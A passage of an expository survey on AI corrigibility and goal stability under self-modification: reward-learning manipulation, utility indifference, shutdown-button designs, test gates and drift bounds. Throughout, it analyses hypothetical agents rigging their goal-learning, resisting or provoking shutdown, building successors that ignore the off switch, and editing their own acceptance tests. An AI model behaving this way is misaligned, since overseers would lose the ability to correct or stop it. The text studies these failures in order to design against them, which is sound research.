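| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The child still asks the mother, although asking the father would score higher under both goals. If the designers decide in advance that the father's view counts, asking the mother can't change the goal and only loses the child a point. If they choose the mother's view instead, asking her scores 9 and asking the father scores 10, so the child again has no reason to give up a point to ask her.

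Armstrong and colleagues prove four results about such processes:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a possibly larger set of environments, that teaches the same average reward function after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour.
- An agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to score lower than some alternative under every goal it might learn.
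- A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions, which must preserve averages, would make the agent choose such a policy.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because making an unriggable process uninfluenceable can require goals that nobody intended. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each goal. To make it uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues have to invent new goals. When both parents would say "banker", for example, the goal becomes one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. The child's behaviour stays the same.

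An agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and tries to lose. Armstrong's condition about facts would exclude this, because if the coin lands heads, the reversal gives the agent the opposite goal.

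Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid, where the agent walks to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step costs 0.1. They took the mother's view as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one that had this view fixed in advance. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them. It still gave the banker goal half the weight, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by its own goal but −0.1 by the correct one. The other learner fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary learner asked the father, who was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the correct goal, compared with 5.0 for the other learner.

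### Fixing the source in advance

The same remedy works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy. For example, they could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

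This protects the goal from the agent, but it may keep people from learning what the agent discovers. If the controller's survey finds that the road floods at 9, the operators who never switched it on wouldn't know, and would still ask for a limit of 10. Designers could choose a default policy that includes reporting surveys, but they would have to foresee which information people will need. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get much of the work right from the start.

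Human values can also change, a problem Hibbard (2015) considers in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. His agent simulates people to estimate how much they value each history. If it always uses people's latest values, it can raise its score by making them easier to please. Using their values from a fixed date removes that incentive, but the designers would want to move the date forward from time to time. Because each of the agent's calculations assumes the date will stay constant, the agent may rewrite itself to cancel the updates.

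Hibbard's answer is to use people's latest values but give a score of 0 to any action that makes them value the same events more than before. This would discourage some honest teaching as well as manipulation. For example, the controller would score 0 for telling the town about rare birds on the reservoir if that led people to value the reservoir more. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the method works, and suggests estimating the probability that it does.

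People may also still be learning how to get what they want, so their choices may not reliably show their goals. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer trying to infer a learner's reward function from behaviour that is poor at first and improves. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that none are possible in other cases. The observer only watches and cannot steer the learner.

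### A stable goal or a correctable one

An agent that keeps its learning rule through every rewrite also keeps any mistakes in the rule. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They study shutdown as the simplest correction and set five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

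A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't meet these requirements. If the reward is too low, the agent will pay to keep people away from the button, and if it is too high, the agent may do harm to make them press it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people stop it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

- N if nobody presses the button
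- S + f(a) if somebody does

N is utility by the normal goal, S rewards a proper shutdown, and a is the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction f(a) is

E(N, given no press and a) − E(S, given a press and a)

The correction makes being pressed and not being pressed equally good for the agent in expectation. The agent will therefore give up nothing to change the chance of a press, and it will shut down if one comes.

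The property does not pass to successors. Suppose the reservoir's controller must write software for some new gates. Version A ignores the button and earns 10 by the normal goal, while version B obeys it and earns 9.99. If someone presses the button, the shutdown score S is −1000 for A and 0 for B. The correction for A is 10 + 1000 = 1010, so A is worth −1000 + 1010 = 10 after a press. B is worth 0 + 9.99 = 9.99. The controller therefore chooses A, and Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small A's advantage under the normal goal and however bad the failure to shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls for an agent that prefers to keep its switch when it modifies itself, and this formula does not produce that preference.

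The agent also plans as if the shutdown button will never be pressed. Suppose it receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the flip has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down whenever the coin lands tails.

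Armstrong extended indifference to changes of goal. When his agent switches from utility function u to v, it also receives a constant that cancels the expected gain or loss. It therefore maximises u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. But before the switch, it would sacrifice any amount of v for a tiny gain in u. Armstrong also acknowledges that the agent may let its updating system decay, or may build successors that lack one.

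### Newer designs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five aims in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. If the gaps between the aims' weights are large enough, the agent's best policy in a single round satisfies all four safety aims. Nayebi extends the result to agents that create other agents over many rounds, and bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its aims imperfectly.

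For one permitted choice of weights (10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, with all scores between −1 and 1), the chance of failure in a single round is at most

planning error + 4 × error in the learned score

If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 5% a round, which is much weaker than an invariant. The error limit must also hold for every possible history, including those unlike the training data, and new information is likely to produce such histories. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Such utilities would stop a large task reward from outweighing obedience, but they would not prevent a mistake about what counts as obedience.

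Hudson instead transforms an existing goal. The agent is first allowed to refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing them. Its reward for each action is then the value the original goal would give that action if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no future goal to protect.

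Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10, with a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way. A detour to disable the requests costs 1, and the bonus is 0.1:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

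The transformed robot goes directly and accepts any request. Hudson proves that the transformation makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance before the first update request. The proof assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, which is similar to the fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues. The robot may still prevent an update if doing so doesn't make it do worse on its goal, so designers must make sure that tampering always does. The robot also evaluates its plans as if it will refuse updates, so it may start work that would be dangerous to leave half finished.

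An extension passes corrigibility on to any agents the system creates. This goes further than utility indifference, but it assumes we already know which actions would create an agent that isn't corrigible. When successors are more complex than their builder, identifying those actions may be as hard as the original problem. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrarily altered agent will ever stop being corrigible, although auditors can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

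*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. Corrigibility would then no longer compete with a task, but the agent would still have some reason to stay switched on. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to shut down reflects that it won't be able to help its user correct it once it is off.

Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes being switched off the AI's main goal. A weak AI can't reach its off button, so it does its assigned work, while one strong enough to escape its confinement shuts itself down. Conitzer argues in an informal theorem that nobody will create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold: any dangerous AI could escape, a less capable AI that can also escape comes first, that AI presses the button immediately, and people then stop building stronger ones.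 A self-modifying system could break the second assumption by gaining several abilities in a single rewrite. A weak AI might also threaten people until they pressed the button, which is why Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no wish to cause its own shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe should encourage people to stop it. It also requires obedience only in specified circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request can vary. This makes sense for a machine holding back a flood, but the agent must judge correctly which circumstances it is in. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulators should rely on permissions and outside controls that don't need the agent's cooperation.

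## Accepting changes by test instead of proof

A gate outside the agent can accept or reject each self-modification the agent proposes, without needing the agent's cooperation. A Gödel machine's gate requires a proof, but most practical systems use tests instead. The agent proposes a change to its code, prompts or weights, and the gate tries the new version on a set of tasks. The new version replaces the old one if it does better.

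*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several acceptance checks for language-model agents that rewrite the software around a fixed model. MOSS tests each change on tasks that failed in use, asks the user for approval and can restore the old version. Self-Harness accepts a change only if the average score rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* warns that changes selected by measured performance may suit only the test tasks or make the agent lose skills it had.

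### Sound and complete gates

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic gate could always decide correctly. They treat an agent as a program with a true score, which may be impossible to compute. A change is an improvement if the new program has a higher true score than the old one. The gate must always finish and answer yes or no. It can have two desirable properties:

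- **Soundness.** Every change the gate accepts is an improvement.
- **Completeness.** The gate accepts every improvement.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate has both properties for all programs. Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose the present program p outputs 0, and someone proposes replacing it with a program q that works as follows:

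1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The program q needs its own code to run the gate on itself, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists.

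For a gate that judges single changes, this is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. But their method also covers a task that looks easier, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. The generator can put first a version of q that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, then fill the rest of the list with copies of p. The gate is then wrong if it picks q, and if it doesn't, it misses the only improvement.

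Random decisions don't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, accepts each improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. If it finishes on every sequence of tosses, an ordinary program could work through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

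Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and an agent may learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not an automatic procedure.

### Time limits and what they hide

The guarantees hold again if every part of the problem has a limit that the gate can compute in advance. The score must count only what a program does within T steps, and the gate must consider a limited number of proposals and allow a limited time to generate each one. The gate can then run every program up to the limit and compare the results. The trick with q fails because q would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so q would score 0.

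This gate is sound and finds an improvement whenever one is on its list, but only by the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly for any to count. Each update speeds up one task and gives up on another:

| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
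|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates. No deception is involved, and none of the programs refers to itself or to the gate. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest using one from time to time. Month-long tests of the reservoir's release rules would have the same weakness. A test in January could favour a rule that stores more water for electricity and leaves no room for the high inflows of April.

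### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out an automatic gate that is both sound and complete for all programs. Either property alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is sound if its proof system is, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every change that such a gate would accept, but it could not list every improvement, because confirming one may require knowing that the old program would run forever.

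The theorem therefore implies a tradeoff between safety and progress, but it does not rule out a lasting invariant. A gate that rejects every change it cannot verify preserves the invariant, although the agent may miss many useful changes. Verifying that a change preserves the invariant is also easier than verifying that it makes the agent better.

Such a gate can be complete if programs are restricted to a certain form. The reservoir's eleven-level test, for example, is complete if the controller must write each release rule as a table of eleven numbers, because a table can't run forever or call the gate. The controller then can't use any rule that doesn't fit in such a table.

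### Error budgets

A gate that tests a change on a sample of tasks can also be wrong by chance, and the risk of accepting a bad change grows with the number of bad changes it tests. If the gate has a 0.1% chance of accepting each bad change, it has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 independent ones.

The designers can prevent this by making the tests stricter over time. If they allow the t-th change an error probability of

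0.01 / (t(t + 1)) = 0.01 × (1/t − 1/(t + 1))

most of the terms cancel when added, and the total after T changes is 0.01 × (1 − 1/(T + 1)). This stays below 1% forever. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the total, even if the errors are related.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that uses statistical tests to decide whether to accept each change. The gate fixes the new version and the method of comparison, sets aside part of the error budget, and only then draws fresh test data. Failed attempts also use up the budget. They prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most the total budget. This bound holds even when the agent bases its proposals on earlier results, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

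In one experiment, an agent adjusted a program for numerical integration in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In 76.5% of runs with only a quick test of eight tasks, the agent adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. It never did so with the statistical gate, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate required almost nine times as much testing. However, a simpler gate that allowed a 5% error on every test also made no mistakes and required less testing.

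In simulations with random effects, the error budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect, and the agents ended with lower scores because the gate also rejected more of the useful changes. The budget provides a guarantee that the simpler gate lacks, but these experiments don't show that it leads to better agents.

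Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier, using 25,000 test images for each decision. The gate accepted a new version that corrected 3,941 of the old version's errors and introduced 954 new ones. It rejected the next version, which corrected 401 errors and introduced 405. This run shows that the procedure works, but two decisions are too few to measure its error rate. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory, because the records of those runs do not establish that the accepted changes met the required standard.

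### The price of stricter tests

Small improvements become hard to accept as the permitted error shrinks. In one setting, Wu and colleagues calculate that a gate limited to 512 observations accepts a certain small improvement 29% of the time when the permitted error is 5%. By the tenth attempt, the permitted error is about 0.05%, and the gate accepts the same improvement less than 5% of the time. Even the best possible test would accept it less than 15% of the time.

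*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* proves a general result of this kind for gates that classify each change from a fixed set of measurements, when safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements. If the permitted error shrinks as the budget above does, such a gate accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average, however long it runs.

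Suppose an agent proposes a million safe changes, the permitted errors add up to 1, and the measurements of safe and unsafe changes differ on average by one standard deviation. The best classifier would then accept about 87 of them, while a sound verifier that recognised half of the safe changes would accept 500,000. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that every classifier gate failed in 18 test configurations, although no finite experiment can fully test a claim about infinitely many changes.

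The paper's example of a sound verifier starts from weights with a known safety margin m. If moving the weights by a distance r changes the behaviour by at most L × r, every change smaller than m/L is safe. To move further, the agent needs a new proof of the margin at its new weights. On GPT-2, a small language model, this method accepted 35% of safe changes, but its guarantee depended on an estimate of L.

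Both results assume that the evidence for each change stays equally limited, but a gate can collect more as its standard rises, so neither result means that every statistical gate must stop. A formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 11,700 comparisons as enough to detect a gain of 5 percentage points 90% of the time on the first attempt under the 1% budget, and about 27,000 on the thousandth. The requirement grows slowly, but every comparison needs valid new data, and detecting smaller gains takes far more of it.

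Gates also work less well when an agent is already good. Cai and colleagues compare a change's gains on tasks the agent was failing with its possible losses on the rest. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and improvements on those tasks raise its overall average by 6 points. If the gate lets performance on the other 80% shift by up to 5 points on average, the guaranteed gain is 6 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points. An agent that succeeds on 96% of its tasks can gain at most 4 points, but the possible loss under the same gate is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, so the gate rejects every change. Measuring each change's actual losses more closely would let the gate accept further improvements.

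### Averages and changing data

A gate that compares average scores could work correctly and still accept a release rule that generates more electricity but occasionally floods the road, so a higher average does not guarantee that the invariant holds. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. The designers could count floods instead, but 2,000 simulated days without one would still be compatible with a risk of about 0.19% a day, or about one flood every year and a half.

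The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test data. Suppose the controller tests a new release rule on records from dry years, and the new rule scores 90 while the old one scores 88. In wet years the new rule scores 50 and the old one 80. If a fifth of future years are wet, the new rule will average 82 and the old one 86.4. The gate makes no statistical error in accepting the new rule, because that rule is better in dry years. Testing on more dry-year records would not prevent the mistake, since they would only strengthen the evidence for the new rule.

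To allow for such shifts, Cai and colleagues take the guaranteed gains and subtract a measure of how far the distribution has moved. This requires knowing how large the shift is, and even a modest shift can cancel a small gain. Starting a fresh error budget for the new conditions does not solve the problem, because the old records still contain little information about wet years.

A self-modifying agent can cause the shift itself. Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that such an agent may produce both the data it learns from and the tests used to evaluate it, while standard guarantees assume that these come from elsewhere. If this assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer proves it. Sengupta combines statistical gates like those of Wu and colleagues with other controls and leaves open whether the whole system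 is safe.

The agent in that work also writes its own tests for software repairs. The system uses only tests that the unrepaired program fails, which excludes tests that anything would pass. With the full set of controls, the agent solved 28 of 52 problems instead of 24 using one model, and 34 instead of 29 using another, in single runs. These runs left out the statistical gate on changes to the agent's software because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about that gate.

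### Changes that outrun the evidence

An agent can also change itself so much that its data no longer tell it which predictions to trust. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this danger. They first called the paper *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. Their agent learns prediction rules from examples and can change five things:

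- its learning algorithm
- the family of rules it can represent
- its architecture
- the machine and memory it runs on
- the procedure that selects and approves changes

The agent makes a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility on the evidence it has. But the same change may make it impossible for the agent to learn reliably later.

Wang and colleagues measure the capacity of a family of rules by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the family of rules that label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree d has VC dimension d + 1.

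The main theorem is that the agent keeps a guarantee that holds for any fixed distribution of data exactly when the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family of rules separately is not enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move between infinitely many such families might be able to reach every possible rule.

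If the combined capacity is finite, a large enough sample gives a close estimate of the error of every reachable rule at once, so the agent can safely choose the rule that does best on the sample. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples m, there are 2m points that the reachable rules can label in every possible way. If the true labels of these points are random, an agent that has seen m examples knows the labels of at most half the points and can only guess the rest, so on average it is wrong on at least a quarter of all 2m points.

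Wang and colleagues prove that an agent will cross this boundary if it can always add capacity without fitting its data worse and its utility function directly rewards capacity. Few designers would include such a reward. Without that reward, the theorem shows that unlimited growth would be harmful but not that the agent will choose it.

Their remedy is a gate that accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The error on separate test data must fall by more than a margin that covers sampling error, and the new rules must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ. Unlike Wu and colleagues' gate, theirs can reuse its test data, because the error estimate holds for every rule in the family at once.

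This gate also stops accepting changes eventually. If the first rule has an error of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes. The limit on capacity can also exclude what the agent needs to learn. If flooding depends on snowmelt and no rule in the family can represent snowmelt, the agent will never find the right rule, though it will find a good one within the family.

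In one experiment, a learner can add polynomial terms up to degree 30. Wang and colleagues compare their gate with other policies, including one that accepts any increase in capacity that does not raise the training error. Overfitting is easy with only 150 training examples and 35% of the labels flipped at random, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but is little evidence of how often real agents would have this problem. Another experiment keeps the family of rules fixed and limits the total size of the learner's updates.

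### Who may change the test

If the agent can edit the gate, it can remove either condition. Wang and colleagues require that the gate stay fixed or that every change to it preserve the limit on capacity, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate itself. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the test data, the scoring and the record of the error budget out of the agent's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a working system that does this, limits network access and scans test runs for signs of cheating.

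However, a fixed test may be wrong. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets an agent change its local test only when that test disagrees with a real-world evaluation, so the agent can use new information to correct the test but cannot loosen it at will. The system also restricts which components the agent may edit. The paper acknowledges that these precautions can block useful changes.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a gate should also protect the agent's ability to learn from correction. The paper calls an agent teachable if it can still take in new human information after any permitted series of self-modifications. An agent could lose this ability by discarding concepts such as deception, by giving corrections less weight, or by rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct.

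An agent may treat each correction as an isolated exception, so Wang and colleagues suggest giving it a fixed set of corrections after each change and measuring how well it applies what it learned to new cases. They would have the gate reject changes that push the result below a set minimum. They accept that keeping an agent teachable may reduce its performance, and compare this to keeping a safe braking distance.

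The evidence is a small experiment in which one learner stops training at a limit and another continues. Their accuracy is almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training loss grows from 0.030 to 0.058. The same corrections then improve accuracy on new cases by 0.50 points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second. That 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.4 points, so it supports the claim only weakly.

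An agent that learns readily from corrections may also learn from forged ones. Wang and colleagues require the agent to behave acceptably now and to be open to correction, but the gate still needs a rule for whose corrections to accept.

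## Drift over many changes, and how it can be corrected

If a gate compares each new version only with the previous one, it can accept a long series of small changes that add up to a large one. Suppose the reservoir's controller stores its limit of 10 in memory, and each rewrite may copy the number with an error of up to 0.02. If every rewrite raises the number by the full 0.02, the stored limit reaches 12 after 100 rewrites, and the road floods.

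Designers can rule this out by treating the invariant as a distance. Let d be the distance between the system's present goal and the intended one, which here is the difference between the stored limit and 10. The invariant is that d never exceeds some maximum. Suppose every change satisfies

new d ≤ c × old d + e

where e is the largest error one change can add and c is the share of the old error that remains after any correction. If nothing corrects the limit, c is 1, and with e at 0.02, d can reach 2 after 100 changes. If each rewrite also removes a tenth of the error it inherits, c is 0.9. A system that starts with d at or below 0.2 then stays there however often it changes, because 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. "d is at most 0.2" is therefore an inductive invariant.

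Whenever c is below 1, the ceiling on the error is e/(1 − c). An error that starts above the ceiling shrinks towards it. For example, a stored limit of 12 would be within 0.21 of the intended value after 50 changes. Weak correction helps much less, because the ceiling is 2 if each rewrite removes only a hundredth of the old error.

The guarantee is also weaker if random errors have no maximum size. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models an agent that drifts at a steady rate α, recovers at γ times its current drift, and receives random shocks. Its drift averages α/γ in the long run, which is 0.2 if α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1. But the shocks will eventually carry the drift past any limit, so a system can break the invariant even if its average drift always stays low. With those values and a shock size σ of 0.05, the chance that drift exceeds 0.5 at a given moment is at most 2.7% by the paper's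 formula.

### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel, who doubts that designers can keep any part of an advanced system fixed, wants the system itself to keep its goal steady. He adds a metagoal, which is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. His metagoal for goal stability requires each change to be smaller than the last:

distance(next goal, present goal) < c × distance(present goal, previous goal)

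Suppose c is 0.9, so each change is at most 0.9 times as large as the one before. If the first change moves the limit by 0.02, all the changes together move it by less than 0.2. But this rule only restricts the size of each change, so the total can still end up far from the intended goal. If the first change is 1, the total can approach 10, and nothing brings the goal back.

The rule also leaves less and less room for learning. Fifty changes after that first step of 0.02, the largest permitted step is about 0.0001. If a controller then learned that the road floods at 9, it could not lower its limit to match.

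Goertzel does not expect the changes in a real system to shrink to nothing, because the environment and the system's own thinking keep disturbing its goals. He compares the system to a damped spring that random knocks keep in motion, and expects the goal to fluctuate without drifting away. However, the metagoal only makes the changes smaller, and does not pull the goal back towards a particular point as a spring would. If the changes settle at a size of 0.01 in random directions, the goal will typically be about 0.1 from where it started after 100 changes, and about 1 away after 10,000.

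The proposal relies on the contraction mapping theorem. A function F is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed number below 1. Applying F repeatedly then leads from any starting point toward the same fixed point, which F leaves unchanged. For example, F(x) = 0.9x + 1 takes 12 to 11.8, then to 11.62, and gradually toward 10. In Goertzel's version, the points are probability distributions over the system's states, and F describes how the system develops over an interval of time. At the fixed point, the system still thinks and changes, but its overall pattern of behavior is statistically the same in every interval.

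Goertzel only sketches why F would be a contraction, and the sketch has a gap. The metagoal compares successive goals of one system, but a contraction must bring two systems with different goals closer together. Two controllers that never change their limits of 10 and 12 are stable, yet their limits stay 2 apart. If F were a contraction, both controllers would end up with the same goals on average, whatever goals they started with. The theorem therefore protects the designers' goal only if that goal is the fixed point, and the metagoal does not ensure that it is.

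Goertzel acknowledges that the argument could fail if the system spends too little effort on the metagoal, if rare shocks outweigh its usual progress, or if the measure of distance omits something important. In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure can change too, as long as their changes also shrink. To analyze this, he introduces a second measure that never changes, and assumes that steps which shrink by the system's own measure also shrink by the fixed one. If the system's measure came to ignore flooding, this assumption would fail, and the goal could move a long way without the system detecting it.

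Goertzel would let some goals keep changing, but by no more than an amount k in each interval, an approach he calls moderated goal evolution. One version relies on Schauder's theorem, which concerns continuous functions from a compact, convex set to itself. Roughly, a set is compact if, for any desired accuracy, a finite number of its members can approximate all the others, and convex if a mixture of any two members is also a member.

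Schauder's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but not that the system will reach it. For example, the function F(x) = 12 − x maps the levels from 0 to 12 onto themselves and has a fixed point at 6, but a system that starts at 10 alternates between 10 and 2 forever. Goertzel suggests that the system could search for a nearly fixed point by simulating many variants of itself. He expects this to suit minds with far more computing power than people have.

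Limiting how fast a goal changes does not limit how far it can eventually move. With k at 0.02, the goal can still be 2 away after 100 intervals, as if nothing had corrected it. A slow pace mainly helps by giving people time to notice the change and object. Goertzel also describes a hybrid system that switches between stability and moderated evolution, and could abandon both if it saw no other way to survive or grow. That exception would remove the protection in an emergency, when a mistaken change of goal could do the most harm.

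### Goals that grow back

These metagoals apply to changes a system chooses. In July 2026, Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* extended the idea to changes a system undergoes without choosing them, such as damage, forgetting and tampering. In his example, if someone deleted the statement of a goal, a chatbot whose goal is a line in its prompt would lose the goal, but an honest person would remain honest because memories, habits and relationships all support honesty. Goertzel says that a system possesses a goal if the rest of the system would rebuild the goal and the goal's control over behavior.

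To make this measurable, he defines a quantity that is zero when the goal is intact and rises as supporting memories and connections disappear. The system has the goal if its normal operation lowers this quantity and damage raises it only in proportion to the amount of damage. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function and use it to prove that systems are stable. The standard choice is the expected time to recover.

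Goertzel uses the term "regenerative depth" for the amount of damage a goal can survive. Engineers could estimate it by copying the system into a sandbox, deleting parts of the copy, and timing how long the goal takes to return. Goertzel would check the estimate by using it to predict how the system recovers from kinds of damage the engineers have not tried.

He argues that vetting changes and repairing damage each fail without the other. In the recursion, repair lowers c and the gate limits e. Without repair, c is 1, so if ordinary wear adds 0.02 a month, the error can reach 2 in 100 months even if the gate never accepts a bad rewrite. Without a gate, e has no limit, and one large rewrite can do more harm than the system can repair.

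With both the gate and repair in place, the drift stays below a ceiling if repair between changes lowers it by more than the next round of changes and damage raises it. The gate can therefore accept larger rewrites when the system has more time to recover between them. If one round of repair removes a tenth of the drift, each change can add up to 0.02 without pushing the drift above a ceiling of 0.2. Ten rounds of repair between changes would raise that limit to about 0.13.

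Goertzel plans to write the repair process as rules that rebuild missing parts of a goal from the parts that survive. Since the rules may run in different orders, engineers must check that every order rebuilds the same goal. An attacker could also weaken a goal without changing it directly, by leaving the repair process too little computing time, so Goertzel would guarantee that process a minimum share. When he published the post, he had worked out the theory but had not yet run the experiments.

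A reader points out in a comment under Goertzel's post that the dial cannot distinguish damage from a justified revision, which is a serious problem. If the operators lower the controller's limit to 9 after the survey but leave the memories from which it learned the old limit, the repair rules may treat the new limit as damage and restore 10. The rules would also restore a bad goal just as they would a good one. To change the goal, the operators would have to revise everything from which the system could rebuild it.

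### Who measures the distance?

To correct its goal, a system needs some evidence of what the goal should be. A controller that checks its limit only against the previous copy's will treat 10.02 as correct once the copy with a limit of 10 is gone.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a similar problem in models that train repeatedly on their own output. In a simple statistical setting, they show that c = 1 when a model retrains without a check, so nothing pulls it towards the truth. If an outside verifier rejects implausible outputs, c falls below 1 and the model moves towards a fixed point. The verifier's assumptions determine that point, so if they are wrong, a model that begins close to the truth can get worse as the verifier corrects it. If the people checking the controller wrongly thought the limit should be 11, they would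 gradually move a correct controller towards 11.

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Each time, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images selected the most realistic 10% for the retraining. The best generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images became much worse, and with weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed. The strong verifier helped because it supplied information that the generator lacked.

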